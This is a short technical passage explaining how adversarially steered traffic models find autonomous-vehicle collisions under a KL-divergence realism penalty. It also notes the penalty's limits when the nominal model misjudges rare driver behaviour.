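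The other remedy is to penalise unrealistic traffic while generating it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, push a learned traffic model towards collisions and charge a cost for each push. The total cost equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered distribution q and the nominal distribution p. For any q that always fails,

D_KL(q, p) = D_KL(q, p(τ | failure)) + ln(1/μ)

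The last term doesn't depend on q, so among distributions that fail every time, the failure distribution has the smallest penalty. For a failure probability of one in a million, that penalty is 13.8. The penalty therefore favours plausible crashes over absurd ones, but if it is too strong, it will prevent most crashes. On nuScenes, the method improved collision discovery by 9% over the strongest competing method while keeping the traffic realistic by the researchers' measures.

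Both remedies measure realism by the nominal distribution, which is least reliable for extreme behaviour. If a traffic model gives a dangerous swerve a probability of 10⁻¹² per trip, but drivers do it once in a million trips, the weights will make the resulting crashes look a million times rarer than they are, and the penalty will steer the search away from them.
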